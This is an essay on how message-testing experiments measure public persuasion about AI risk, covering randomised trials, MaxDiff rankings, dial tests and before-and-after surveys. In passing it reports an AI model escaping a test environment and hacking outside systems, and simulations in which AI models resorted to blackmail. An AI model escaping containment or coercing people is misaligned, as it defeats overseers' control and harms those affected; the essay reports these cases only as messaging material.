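# What message-testing experiments can and cannot show about communicating AI risk

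## What a message test is and what it is used to decide

A message test is any study that compares messages to choose what to say to an audience. Companies and election campaigns often run them, and so do organisations that want tighter control of advanced AI. Suppose one such organisation can afford a single advertisement and has two drafts. One is about AI harming people alive now, with examples such as lost jobs and children who confide in chatbots instead of people. The other is about humanity losing its future, through extinction or through AI systems taking over decisions that people used to make. Both end by asking for the same law. The staff disagree about which draft will win more support for it, so they pay for a test.

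The drafts use different frames. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. Two accurate frames can leave a reader thinking about different things.

Campaigns face this choice more often now because they have changed their audience. For about a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to get elite institutions to take seriously the existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). Some of the effort has since moved to social video. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube science programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Funders also want guidance. In a Manifund grant proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the British research group Social Change Lab offered to find at least three to five concerns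 and framings that make people more willing to act, and to brief at least five major funders on the results. So a test can affect which harms a movement talks about and which groups get money to talk about them, as well as the wording of one advertisement.

### How an experiment isolates the effect of a message

A campaign wants to know a message's treatment effect, which is the difference the message makes to an outcome, compared with what the same people would have answered without it. Nobody can observe this directly, because the same person can't both read the message and not read it. Experimenters therefore use random assignment, in which chance decides who reads the message and who goes into a control group that reads nothing or something unrelated (a placebo). With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, prior worry about AI and everything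 else, measured or not. The control group's answers can then stand in for the answers the treated group would have given without the message.

In an invented example, researchers recruit 2,000 adults and randomly assign 1,000 to read the draft about present harms and 1,000 to a control group. Afterwards, 52% of the treated group and 49% of the control group support the law, so the estimated treatment effect is 3 percentage points. About 49% of the treated group would have supported the law anyway, so the 52% figure is not the share of readers the message persuaded. The effect is also a net figure, so more than 3% of readers may have changed their minds. The draft might have won over 8% and put off 5%.

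The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval around the 3-point estimate runs from about a 1-point drop in support for the law to about a 7-point rise, so the result is compatible with both a useless message and a rather good one. With 5,000 in each group, the interval would run from roughly a 1-point rise to a 5-point rise.

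Studies use different answer scales, so researchers often compare effects by converting them into standard deviation (SD) units, which express an effect relative to how widely answers vary. For a yes-or-no question that 49% of people answer yes, the standard deviation is √(0.49 × 0.51), or about 0.50. An effect of 3 percentage points (0.03) divided by 0.50 is 0.06 SD. If another study used a seven-point scale on which answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a shift of 0.09 points would be the same size. Whether an effect of 0.06 SD is worth paying for depends on how many people the message reaches and how close the political contest is.

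The invented campaign has tested only one draft, so to choose between the two it needs a third group that reads the draft about humanity's future. If 51% of that group support the law, the relevant number is the one-point gap between the drafts, which is smaller than either draft's effect and harder to tell apart from chance. The test compares whole drafts, so if one also has better examples or a warmer tone, the campaign cannot attribute the whole gap to the frame.

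Many message tests have no control group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to record their reactions to a script about AI risk. The first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives did not find convincing. Between rounds, the firm replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's model escaping a test environment and hacking into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious credits the story with "a sizable persuasive effect". The story may have had that effect, but the new script also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these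 changes could have improved participants' reactions. Engagious describes no control group that could separate their effects, and no measure of what participants would have thought without a script. The exercise was therefore a weak basis for estimating how much the script changes people's views, though it was a sensible way to improve a draft.

By contrast, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-controlled experiment on a different subject. The researchers recruited 5,198 people online and randomly assigned them to one of four conditions. One group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented students should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. Two groups discussed the same policy with a chatbot, which presented itself as an AI to one group and as a human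 to the other. A placebo group watched a video about something else. The teacher's video and the chatbots each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points over the placebo group. Among the 3,412 participants who responded again five weeks later, about 5 points of that increase remained.

### From a message to a policy

A 13-point effect would transform most political campaigns, but hardly any get one because so much has to happen between an advertisement and a law.

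| Step | What has to happen in the world | What a typical survey experiment observes |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | A person meets the message and takes it in | Nothing: the researchers put the message in front of everyone in the treated group |
| Accept | The person's view moves | This, usually within minutes |
| Keep | The new view survives the following weeks, and the other side's arguments | Nothing, unless researchers survey the same people again |
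| Act | The person signs, donates, votes or complains to a representative | Usually a stated intention, sometimes a real signature or click |
| Respond | Legislators or officials decide differently | Nothing |

Earlier researchers on attitude change had already separated receiving a message from accepting it. The political scientist John Zaller built this distinction into an influential theory of public opinion, the Receive-Accept-Sample model, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In the model, reception depends mostly on attention. *The RAS Model*, which tests the theory on the Canadian election of 1988, explains that people who follow politics closely are much more likely to hear a message than people who ignore it. Acceptance depends on whether the message fits what a person already leans towards. According to the teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist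 an unwelcome argument only if they know enough to see that it clashes with their leanings. The attentive citizens who are easiest to reach may therefore be the hardest to persuade with a message that conflicts with their politics.

A typical survey experiment uses forced exposure, which means showing the message to people who might never have seen it, or would have ignored it, outside the study. This is reasonable for studying acceptance, but it is a problem when a campaign treats the result as a forecast. If one adult in ten takes in the invented advertisement, a 3-point effect on those adults is only 0.3 points across the population, assuming they are as easily persuaded as the people in the survey.

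Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would survive if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Applying the most pessimistic answer to the 5 points that had lasted gave an effect of 0.05 points, or $100 per persuaded voter at election-season advertising prices. With the median answer, the cost would be about $7. Although the experiment was large and careful, the cost per persuaded voter, which a campaign manager would most like to know, differs by a factor of 14 depending on which expert guess is used. Getting people to receive a chatbot's message was harder still. An advertisement on Meta's platforms offered users a dollar to talk to the bot. It was seen by 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote more than one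 message.

The "sample" part of Zaller's model is a reason for caution about survey answers. People seldom hold a settled opinion on each issue. When a pollster asks, they average over whatever considerations are on their mind at that moment, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise it. People who have just read a paragraph on extinction will answer the next question with extinction on their minds. Some of the measured effect may be a changed view and some may be a thought that was only briefly in mind, and researchers cannot tell these apart from a single survey. People also hear competing messages outside the study. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, modelled citizens who hear two opposing streams of messages, whereas most message tests supply only one.

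People who state a view in a survey may not act on it. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) judged that the core model of his book from twenty years earlier was still sound, but that the book had made too much of the opinions people state in surveys. He cited Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions when polled but give those positions little weight when they vote.

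Whether policy then follows depends partly on salience, meaning how highly people rank an issue against others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when few voters rank an issue highly, institutions and organised interests decide the outcome. In the five-country survey they draw on, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Support for regulation is already broad. In a Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. If that is right, a message that raises support by another 3 points may not address what is holding policy back. A campaign could need a message that makes existing supporters care more,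 which a test that measures only support for a law would not identify.

### What advocates disagree about

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case against leading with extinction. In their message test, existential risk came last of six themes, and they offer three psychological explanations: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead, and targeting people who are both worried about AI and inclined to take civic action. The LessWrong post reaches a similar conclusion about mass mobilisation, citing a randomised trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. In that trial, extinction scored 14 on an index of willingness to act, on which environmental harms scored 100. The post adds that there "isn't just one public", and that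 a message which motivates one group leaves another unmoved. It does not call for dropping the extinction message altogether, and credits ControlAI with using it to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that three years of prominent extinction warnings have produced no mass movement. This is weaker evidence against such warnings than it looks, because no comparable public spent those years hearing about jobs instead, and a failure at any of the five steps would have the same visible result. People may have rejected the warnings or barely received them.

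Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes the other side. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he objects to campaigners who believe in the extinction risk but talk about something else, arguing that listeners notice and stop trusting them. He also thinks avoiding the subject is unnecessary. He describes a dinner at which "concerned" guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping everyone out. Soares's evidence comes from his own meetings with officials, who agreed to meet him and are not the general public, so it can't overturn a survey of voters. But survey experiments do leave out the trust he describes, which builds or drains over many encounters, because a participant who reads one anonymous paragraph has no speaker to trust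 or distrust. In a companion essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares claims that people react very differently to the same concern depending on whether the speaker seems ashamed of it. If so, a test of written text can't measure the effect of the speaker's manner, which may matter most.

Other sceptics suspect that the choice of frame matters little. They can point to persuasion experiments in which different groups respond to a message in much the same way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a hint of the same among specialists. It gave AI experts different readings on AI safety, and opinion shifted slightly towards concern, by similar amounts. But the data were too weak to establish that the readings had any effect, so they cannot show that the effects were equal. Engagious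 settled on a script that uses several frames. It opens with jobs and children, moves to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raises catastrophe. The firm reports that this order worked with both conservatives and liberals.

Part of the disagreement is about what a campaign should count as success, which no message test can settle. Soares wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, and he doubts that a public alarmed about deepfakes or job losses will ever ask for that. The LessWrong post relies on narrower campaigns producing safeguards, such as testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, that are also needed against the larger danger. It concedes that this overlap is the least proven part of its argument. A survey item on "support for AI regulation" doesn't distinguish supporters worried about data centres from supporters worried about extinction.

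## Tests that ask people to judge the messages

The cheapest way to choose between two drafts is to show people both and ask which is better. People can pick the best and worst message from a set, turn a dial while they listen, score a message out of five, or say whether it changed their minds. These answers all measure perceived persuasiveness, meaning how convincing people say a message is, not how much it changes their views. A campaign that chooses its message this way assumes the message people call more convincing also has the larger treatment effect.

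### How MaxDiff produces a ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues rely on a test of this kind when they argue against leading with extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, put 18 short messages about AI to 1,063 people in the United States. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, a survey task in which people repeatedly pick the best and the worst item from small sets. It works like this:

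1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, drawn at random, and picks the most and the least compelling.
2. Those two picks settle five of the six possible pairings among the four messages. The best one beats the other three, and the worst one loses to the two in the middle. Only the order of the middle two stays unknown.
3. The respondent does this 15 times with fresh draws, and so meets each message three or four times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appears about 3,500 times.
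4. The researchers turn the picks into scores. The simplest score is the number of times people picked a message as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message that always wins scores +1, one that always loses scores −1, and one that people pick as best and worst equally often scores 0.

Many researchers fit a statistical model instead of counting. In the usual model, each message has a strength, u, and the chance that people pick it as the best of four is exp(u) divided by the sum of exp(u) for all four messages. Adding the same amount to every u leaves these chances unchanged because the extra factor cancels, so the model measures only relative strength. The simple count has the same limitation. Each question produces exactly one best and one worst, so the scores average about zero whether the 18 messages are all strong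 or all weak.

Trippenbach and colleagues had sensible reasons for choosing MaxDiff over a rating scale. When people rate messages one at a time, they tend to rate most of them highly, and some people rate more generously than others. Making people choose reduces both problems and is easier for them than ranking all 18 messages. The researchers also kept the messages similar in length and weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They say that choosing between messages resembles real life, where people have to prioritise. That may be true of a voter deciding which issue matters most, but it is less true of somebody who sees only one of the messages, in an advertisement on a phone.

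Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" in their abstract.

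Some theme scores also depended heavily on single messages. The mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it lowered the average for its theme. The other two mental health messages averaged about zero. The messages about children had the most consistent scores.

### From "most compelling" to "most likely to act"

Trippenbach and colleagues say in their account of the method that respondents chose the message they found "most compelling", but they introduce the test as a way to find which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They conclude that jobs and children have the highest potential to mobilise people.

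Someone can find a message compelling and have no intention of acting on it. A question about action would be closer to what the researchers want to know, but people would still have to predict their own behaviour. In a MaxDiff task, even a person who would never sign a petition about AI would have to choose one of the four messages as the most likely to make them sign, and that answer would count as much as an activist's.

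In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. So the theme that won the ranking may be a private worry for people rather than a political one.

The ranking could also differ from the order of treatment effects. In an invented example, a campaign has one draft about jobs and another about losing control of AI. It shows both to one group and asks which is more compelling. It then randomly assigns other people to read the jobs draft, the loss-of-control draft or nothing, and asks whether they support a law. Among those who read nothing, 49% support it.

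| Draft | Share who judge it more compelling | Support for the law after reading it | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 70% | 50% | 1 point |
| Losing control of AI | 30% | 53% | 4 points |

Most people in this example already worry about AI and jobs, so they recognise the jobs draft as true and choose it, but they had already taken its point into account. Most readers find the other draft far-fetched, but it tells some of them something new, and a few change their minds. Asking people to judge the messages therefore measures how well each one fits their existing views, not its treatment effect, which depends on telling them something they didn't already think.

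If both effects were five points lower, the jobs draft would lower support by 4 points and the other draft would lower it by 1, but people could still prefer the jobs draft by 70% to 30%. The campaign would then choose a draft that damages its cause, and it could detect the damage only by comparing readers with the group that read nothing. The Seismic test had no control group and didn't measure anybody's views on policy. It is therefore evidence about which concerns Americans found most compelling in October 2025, and much weaker evidence about which message would change their minds. This doesn't mean the test's ranking is wrong, and jobs messages may well persuade more people than extinction messages do.

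### What dial tests add

Having people turn a dial while they listen gives more detail than a MaxDiff score, which covers a whole message. Dial readings can show the sentence at which a sympathetic audience starts to lose patience.

Engagious held its two rounds of dial tests about two weeks apart. In between, the script changed and the full extent of the Hugging Face incident came out. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident before their session, so coverage of it probably doesn't explain the warmer reaction in August. Other AI news might have contributed, and so might differences in who attended, since Engagious doesn't report whether the same people came back.

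In August participants also kept bringing up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The Hugging Face story could have prompted this, but so could the script's new admission about science fiction, as Engagious suggests. To separate the two explanations, the firm would have had to randomly assign people to hear the script with or without the admission, all in the same week.

According to Engagious, the "sizable persuasive effect" was that participants stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering, and many were horrified. But participants in the first round had already supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is right, the better story could not have raised support for the policies much. It may have made people care more about them, which could be valuable, but Engagious reports no measure of that. The firm also doesn't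 report the number of participants or their dial scores, so readers can't judge how large the effect was.

A campaign could still learn a lot from these sessions. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a concept but accepted specific measures, such as a duty on AI companies to report incidents. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules, and one woman asked who would be "regulating the regulators". The claim that AI makes people dumber was unconvincing because participants who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. Writers rarely spot such problems in their own drafts. Engagious also played an optimistic script that an opponent might use, and participants didn't believe much of it, including its claims about health, food production and energy. That result is less reassuring if a campaign's real opponents would write a better script.

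### When a rating and a change of view disagree

Researchers can check ratings against firmer evidence by asking for people's views before and after the message. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an exercise that collected both ratings and before-and-after views. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, called the result "small and scrappy". It recruited about 570 Americans through Positly, an online platform, and surveyed them over four rounds, with 500 of them in the main one.

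Each participant first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. In the main round, 65% of participants gave the same answer twice, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. On average, the real arguments raised the probability by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the estimates, which had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Even this increase might be due to chance. If the roughly 175 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap this wide would occur about one time in fifteen.

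One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom in how much it raised their estimates of the probability of that threat. A campaign that used the ratings to draw up a shortlist could therefore have chosen the control over arguments that raised those estimates more.

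The exact order of these rankings is not very reliable. The 500 people were split among eleven arguments, so only about 45 read each one, and every argument's average rating was between 2 and 3. More importantly, the ratings barely separated an irrelevant argument from the relevant ones. Some people may have been rating how clear the text was or whether they agreed with it, and the claim that AI will make music is easy to agree with.

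The argument from expert opinion did worse at raising probabilities than anything else tested, including the music. The text mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, and many participants had started with a much higher number. One reader of the results suggested that these participants may have lowered their estimates towards the experts'. If so, the argument did persuade them, but in the opposite direction from the one its sponsors intended. Asking participants how compelling they found it wouldn't have revealed this.

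The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Answers given with the slider changed more in both directions, probably because it is hard to land on the same number twice. People who used buttons gave lower probabilities from the start. AI Impacts suspects that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look more acceptable. An average shift of 1.3 points is hard to interpret when the format can affect answers this much.

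The most striking result came from counterarguments. AI Impacts at first listed objections beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. In the rounds without objections, probabilities rose overall. AI Impacts concludes that the objections caused the reversal. That is plausible, and a split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be luck, but people weren't randomly assigned to see objections or not. The comparison is between survey rounds, so differences in who took part or how they answered could have contributed. Experiments that randomly assign opposing messages give better evidence of how a campaign would fare against opposition.

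### Asking people whether they changed their minds

To save time, many surveys don't ask people's views before showing them a message. They ask afterwards whether the message made them more or less concerned. Noah Wilson, an advocate of public outreach on AI risk, did this in a pilot with 100 Americans. Twenty were his friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through the research platform Prolific. Each person spent about three minutes reading one of four texts: a summary of expert concern, an explanation of how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, or a story about humans gradually losing control. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

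In AI Impacts' main round, which asked people for their view before and after reading, only 20% moved towards greater worry. The texts, questions and participants differed, so the gap between 20% and 79% is hard to interpret. But there are good reasons to distrust the larger number. Wilson's friends had a motive to be polite. The paid participants could easily guess what result a survey with a text about AI catastrophe was meant to find. And people who had worried about AI for years, and wanted to say so, had no better option than to answer "more concerned".

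Wilson takes his results as confirmation that outreach works, and cites an effect size of 0.228 for concern (Cohen's f, a measure used when comparing several groups) as a moderate shift. This misreads Cohen's f, which in his analysis measures how far apart the average answers to the four texts were, relative to the variation among people who read the same text. It doesn't measure the effect of reading a text compared with reading nothing. The differences between texts were also not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average on both questions, which justifies little more than including it in a larger study.

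When people answer a question about change with their existing opinion, psychologists call it response substitution. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock 2021) describes a well-known case from 2017, when a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine per cent said more likely. Commentators were appalled, but Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway.

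The researchers tested this idea with lesser-known politicians, so that few participants would already have heard the news. One was Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Asked whether the accusation changed their support for him, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that the accusation hurt Cornish among Democrats.

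Other participants were randomly assigned to read about Cornish with or without the accusation. The accusation had no measurable effect on support among Democrats (the estimate was a rise of 0.02 points on a seven-point scale), but lowered it by about 2 points among Republicans. Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the first version of the question, but their answers sharply contradict the experiment's results. Democrats would have opposed a Republican anyway, so they had little support to withdraw, and they used the question to express their opposition.

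If that explanation is right, people should report less change if they can state their opinion first. Graham and Coppock found that the share who reported any change fell by 10 percentage points when people were first asked how much they supported a politician or policy. The drop was larger among Democrats and Republicans than among independents, who tend to have weaker opinions.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking a different question, which they call the counterfactual format. The survey gives people the information and asks for their opinion, then asks what they would have answered if they hadn't known it. The difference between the two answers is each person's own estimate of the information's effect. The researchers compared both formats with randomised experiments in 20 cases. The usual question about change got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 cases and the counterfactual format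 in 3, figures they restate in their later *Errata*. Some of the true effects were probably close to zero, where getting the direction right is partly luck, but the researchers tested both formats on the same cases.

SurveyMonkey found a similar gap when it asked people about a new COVID variant. With the usual question, 39% said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% with the counterfactual format. SurveyMonkey takes this as a sign that the counterfactual format is more accurate. Graham and Coppock's comparisons with real experiments make that likely, though the lower number alone doesn't show it.

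The new format still asks people to guess about their own minds, and people guess badly. In the Cornish case, their answers put the loss of support at about half a point among Democrats and one point among Republicans, but the experiment had found roughly no loss among Democrats and a two-point loss among Republicans. If Wilson had used this format, he would probably have reported fewer converts, but he would still have needed a group that read none of his texts to check the number.

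### Whether the better-rated message persuades more

To choose between two drafts, a campaign needs to know only which one persuades more, not by how much. A 2018 review by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined whether the message people rate higher is also the more persuasive one. Across 151 comparisons that had both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion, the higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58%, which was not significantly different from chance.

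The ratings picked the more persuasive message in about 88 of the 151 comparisons (58%), and coin tosses would have picked it in about 75. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 66%, so ratings may be no better than chance or modestly better. The 58% could also be an underestimate. Where the studies that measured actual persuasion were small, the less persuasive message would sometimes have come out ahead by chance, and a correct rating would then have counted as a mistake. Even so, a campaign could not rely on ratings to identify the better of two drafts nine times out of ten.

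Defenders of ratings cite a different kind of evidence, the correlation between ratings and outcomes such as attitudes. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), Dillard, Weber and Vail combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitudes, after adjusting for measurement error. They concluded that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns. Noar and colleagues later reviewed six studies that followed people after they saw anti-tobacco messages, and found weaker correlations between ratings and both the intention to quit smoking (0.26) and actually quitting (0.20).

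These correlations compare people, whereas a campaign has to choose between messages. Suppose three people read message A. They rate it 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, then put their support for a law at 30, 50 and 70 out of 100. Three similar people read message B, rate it 3, 5 and 7, and put their support at 35, 55 and 75. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and support is 0.90. Yet message A has the higher average rating (6 against 5), while average support is higher among those who read message B (55 against 50). A campaign that followed the ratings would pick the wrong message, despite a correlation more than twice as strong as the one Dillard, Weber and Vail found. O'Keefe treated such correlations as relevant in his 2018 review but later called that reasoning simply wrong.

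Another argument for using ratings is that judging a message effective may help cause persuasion. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* reports studies of messages that try to persuade through fear. In two surveys of about 200 people each, the data fitted better with judgments of effectiveness leading to persuasion than with the reverse. If so, making a message seem more convincing should help it persuade, other things being equal. But messages often differ in other ways. One may contain a fact that people didn't know, or ask for something they were nearly ready to do, and such differences can outweigh a difference in how convincing the messages seem.

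The better argument for ratings is that they cost less. Testing all 18 Seismic messages in a randomised experiment, with 1,000 people for each message and another 1,000 in a control group, would take 19,000 participants, and the uncertainty around each message's effect would still be about 4 percentage points either way. The MaxDiff survey needed 1,063 people. A campaign with dozens of drafts can reasonably use ratings to drop the ones that people misunderstand or find ridiculous, then run a randomised test on the few that remain. O'Keefe's 58% is an average over many kinds of comparison, and ratings may do better when one of the messages is plainly bad.

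The first stage of this plan could discard a message that would have performed best in the second. People who haven't thought about a claim are likely to rate it badly if it is unfamiliar or unwelcome, and the claim that AI could cause extinction is both. A campaign that cut every existential-risk message after a MaxDiff survey would never learn how those messages affect people's views. It could avoid this by including one or two low-rated messages in the randomised test, which would require more participants but would also show whether its ratings predict the messages' effects.

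Researchers can carry out that second stage without observing what people do. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examines 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The gap in persuasiveness between two versions was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On this evidence, a campaign that assigns its drafts at random and then asks people for their views has a usable guide to which draft would do more to change behaviour, though it can't tell from those views how many people would act.

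## Randomised experiments with a single reading

Once a campaign has cut its drafts down to a few, it can measure how each one affects people's views instead of asking people to judge them. The usual test is a single-exposure design, in which people see a message once and answer questions straight afterwards. The cheapest version has no control group. Researchers ask everyone a question, show everyone the message and ask again. They treat each person's first answer as what that person would have said the second time without the message, which works only if nothing else could have changed the answer in between.

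### Before-and-after surveys

Some of the early evidence on AI risk messages came from surveys of this kind. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make existential risks better known, describes ten of them in its *Paper Summary*. Alexia Georgiadis ran them for the group in early 2023. In each survey, 50 American or Dutch adults read an article or watched a video about AI as a threat to humanity. On average, the 500 participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards.

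Some of this rise is probably real, since the subject was new to most people. When the Observatory asked participants to name three events that might cause human extinction, more than 90% left out AI and robots. But the rise of 6.8 percentage points is about five times what AI Impacts found with its short written arguments. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of it came from the articles and videos and how much from answering the same question twice.

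The Observatory's other headline figure, that 40% of participants became more aware on average, is harder to defend. The Observatory counted participants as more aware if AI moved up their list of likely causes of extinction or appeared on it for the first time, but it did not subtract those who moved AI down. Suppose a video persuades no one, but people answer a little carelessly, so that out of 50 viewers 15 rank AI higher the second time, 15 rank it lower and 20 don't change. This method would credit the video with raising awareness in 30% of viewers. When the Observatory counted successes using the probability estimates, it similarly scored a lower estimate as "no effect".

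A more recent example is a talk Soares gave to about 180 people at Harvard in March 2026, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated the discussion and put counterarguments to Soares, so the two people who measured the event's effect were also the two on stage.

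Of the people who came, 89 completed both surveys. In each survey, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. After the event, 29 chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean, which they calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. With ranges this wide, the median can only stay the same or change by a large amount, so the mean is a better guide to how much the audience's answers changed.

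This was an unusual audience. When AI researchers answered a nearly identical question in 2023, their median answer was 5% and their mean 16%. People who choose to spend an evening hearing why superhuman AI would kill everyone are probably readier than most to take the argument seriously. This self-selection doesn't explain why 29 people raised their estimates, but it limits how far the result applies to other people.

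Dropout between the two surveys threatens the result more directly. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the answers of the 89 who remained would make the event look more persuasive than it was. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people who have just heard an hour of argument about extinction may feel some pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously.

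The largest shifts were among newcomers to the subject. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, whereas none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. This makes sense, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from them. However, participants reported their prior familiarity only after the event, and those who had just changed their minds might well have concluded that they had known very little.

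### What a comparison group corrects

A randomly assigned control group answers the same questions at the same time as the treated group. Second thoughts, boredom, awkward wording and the week's news then affect both groups alike, and researchers remove these effects by subtracting the control group's change from the treated group's.

The results of Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, show the size of the correction. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, as something that thinks or decides, changes people's views. They randomly assigned Americans with no background in computer science to read one of five packets of articles, each seven or eight pages long. Four packets neutrally explained either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and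 products online. The researchers included the fifth, which they called "Doomsday", to check that a single reading could change anybody's views at all. It combined excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

Hou and colleagues tested the Doomsday packet only by comparing the answers its 97 readers gave before and after reading it. But the 718 people in the four neutral groups answered the same questions, so their average change can serve as a comparison.

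| Outcome (five-point scales) | Change among Doomsday readers | Average change among readers of neutral texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

Without the neutral groups, the last row would suggest that reading about AI catastrophe made people slightly less worried about losing control. The drop probably occurred because the researchers changed the questions to avoid repeating them. They first asked people whether they agreed with easy statements, such as that AI systems can influence opinions, and afterwards used bolder ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers, so the comparison with the neutral groups suggests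 that the packet made people more worried. For the other two outcomes, the comparison gives a larger effect than the before-and-after change did, because the neutral articles left people a little more positive about AI.

The comparison text also affects the result. People who had read about recommendation systems became much less likely to agree that humans might lose control than people who had read about language models, perhaps because they had film suggestions in mind when they answered. Using only the language-model groups as the comparison reduces the Doomsday packet's effect on this question from 0.41 points to 0.21. Both figures are correct, but the first is the effect relative to neutral reading about AI in general, and the second is relative to neutral reading about the kind of AI that the packet warns against.

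### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics think extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

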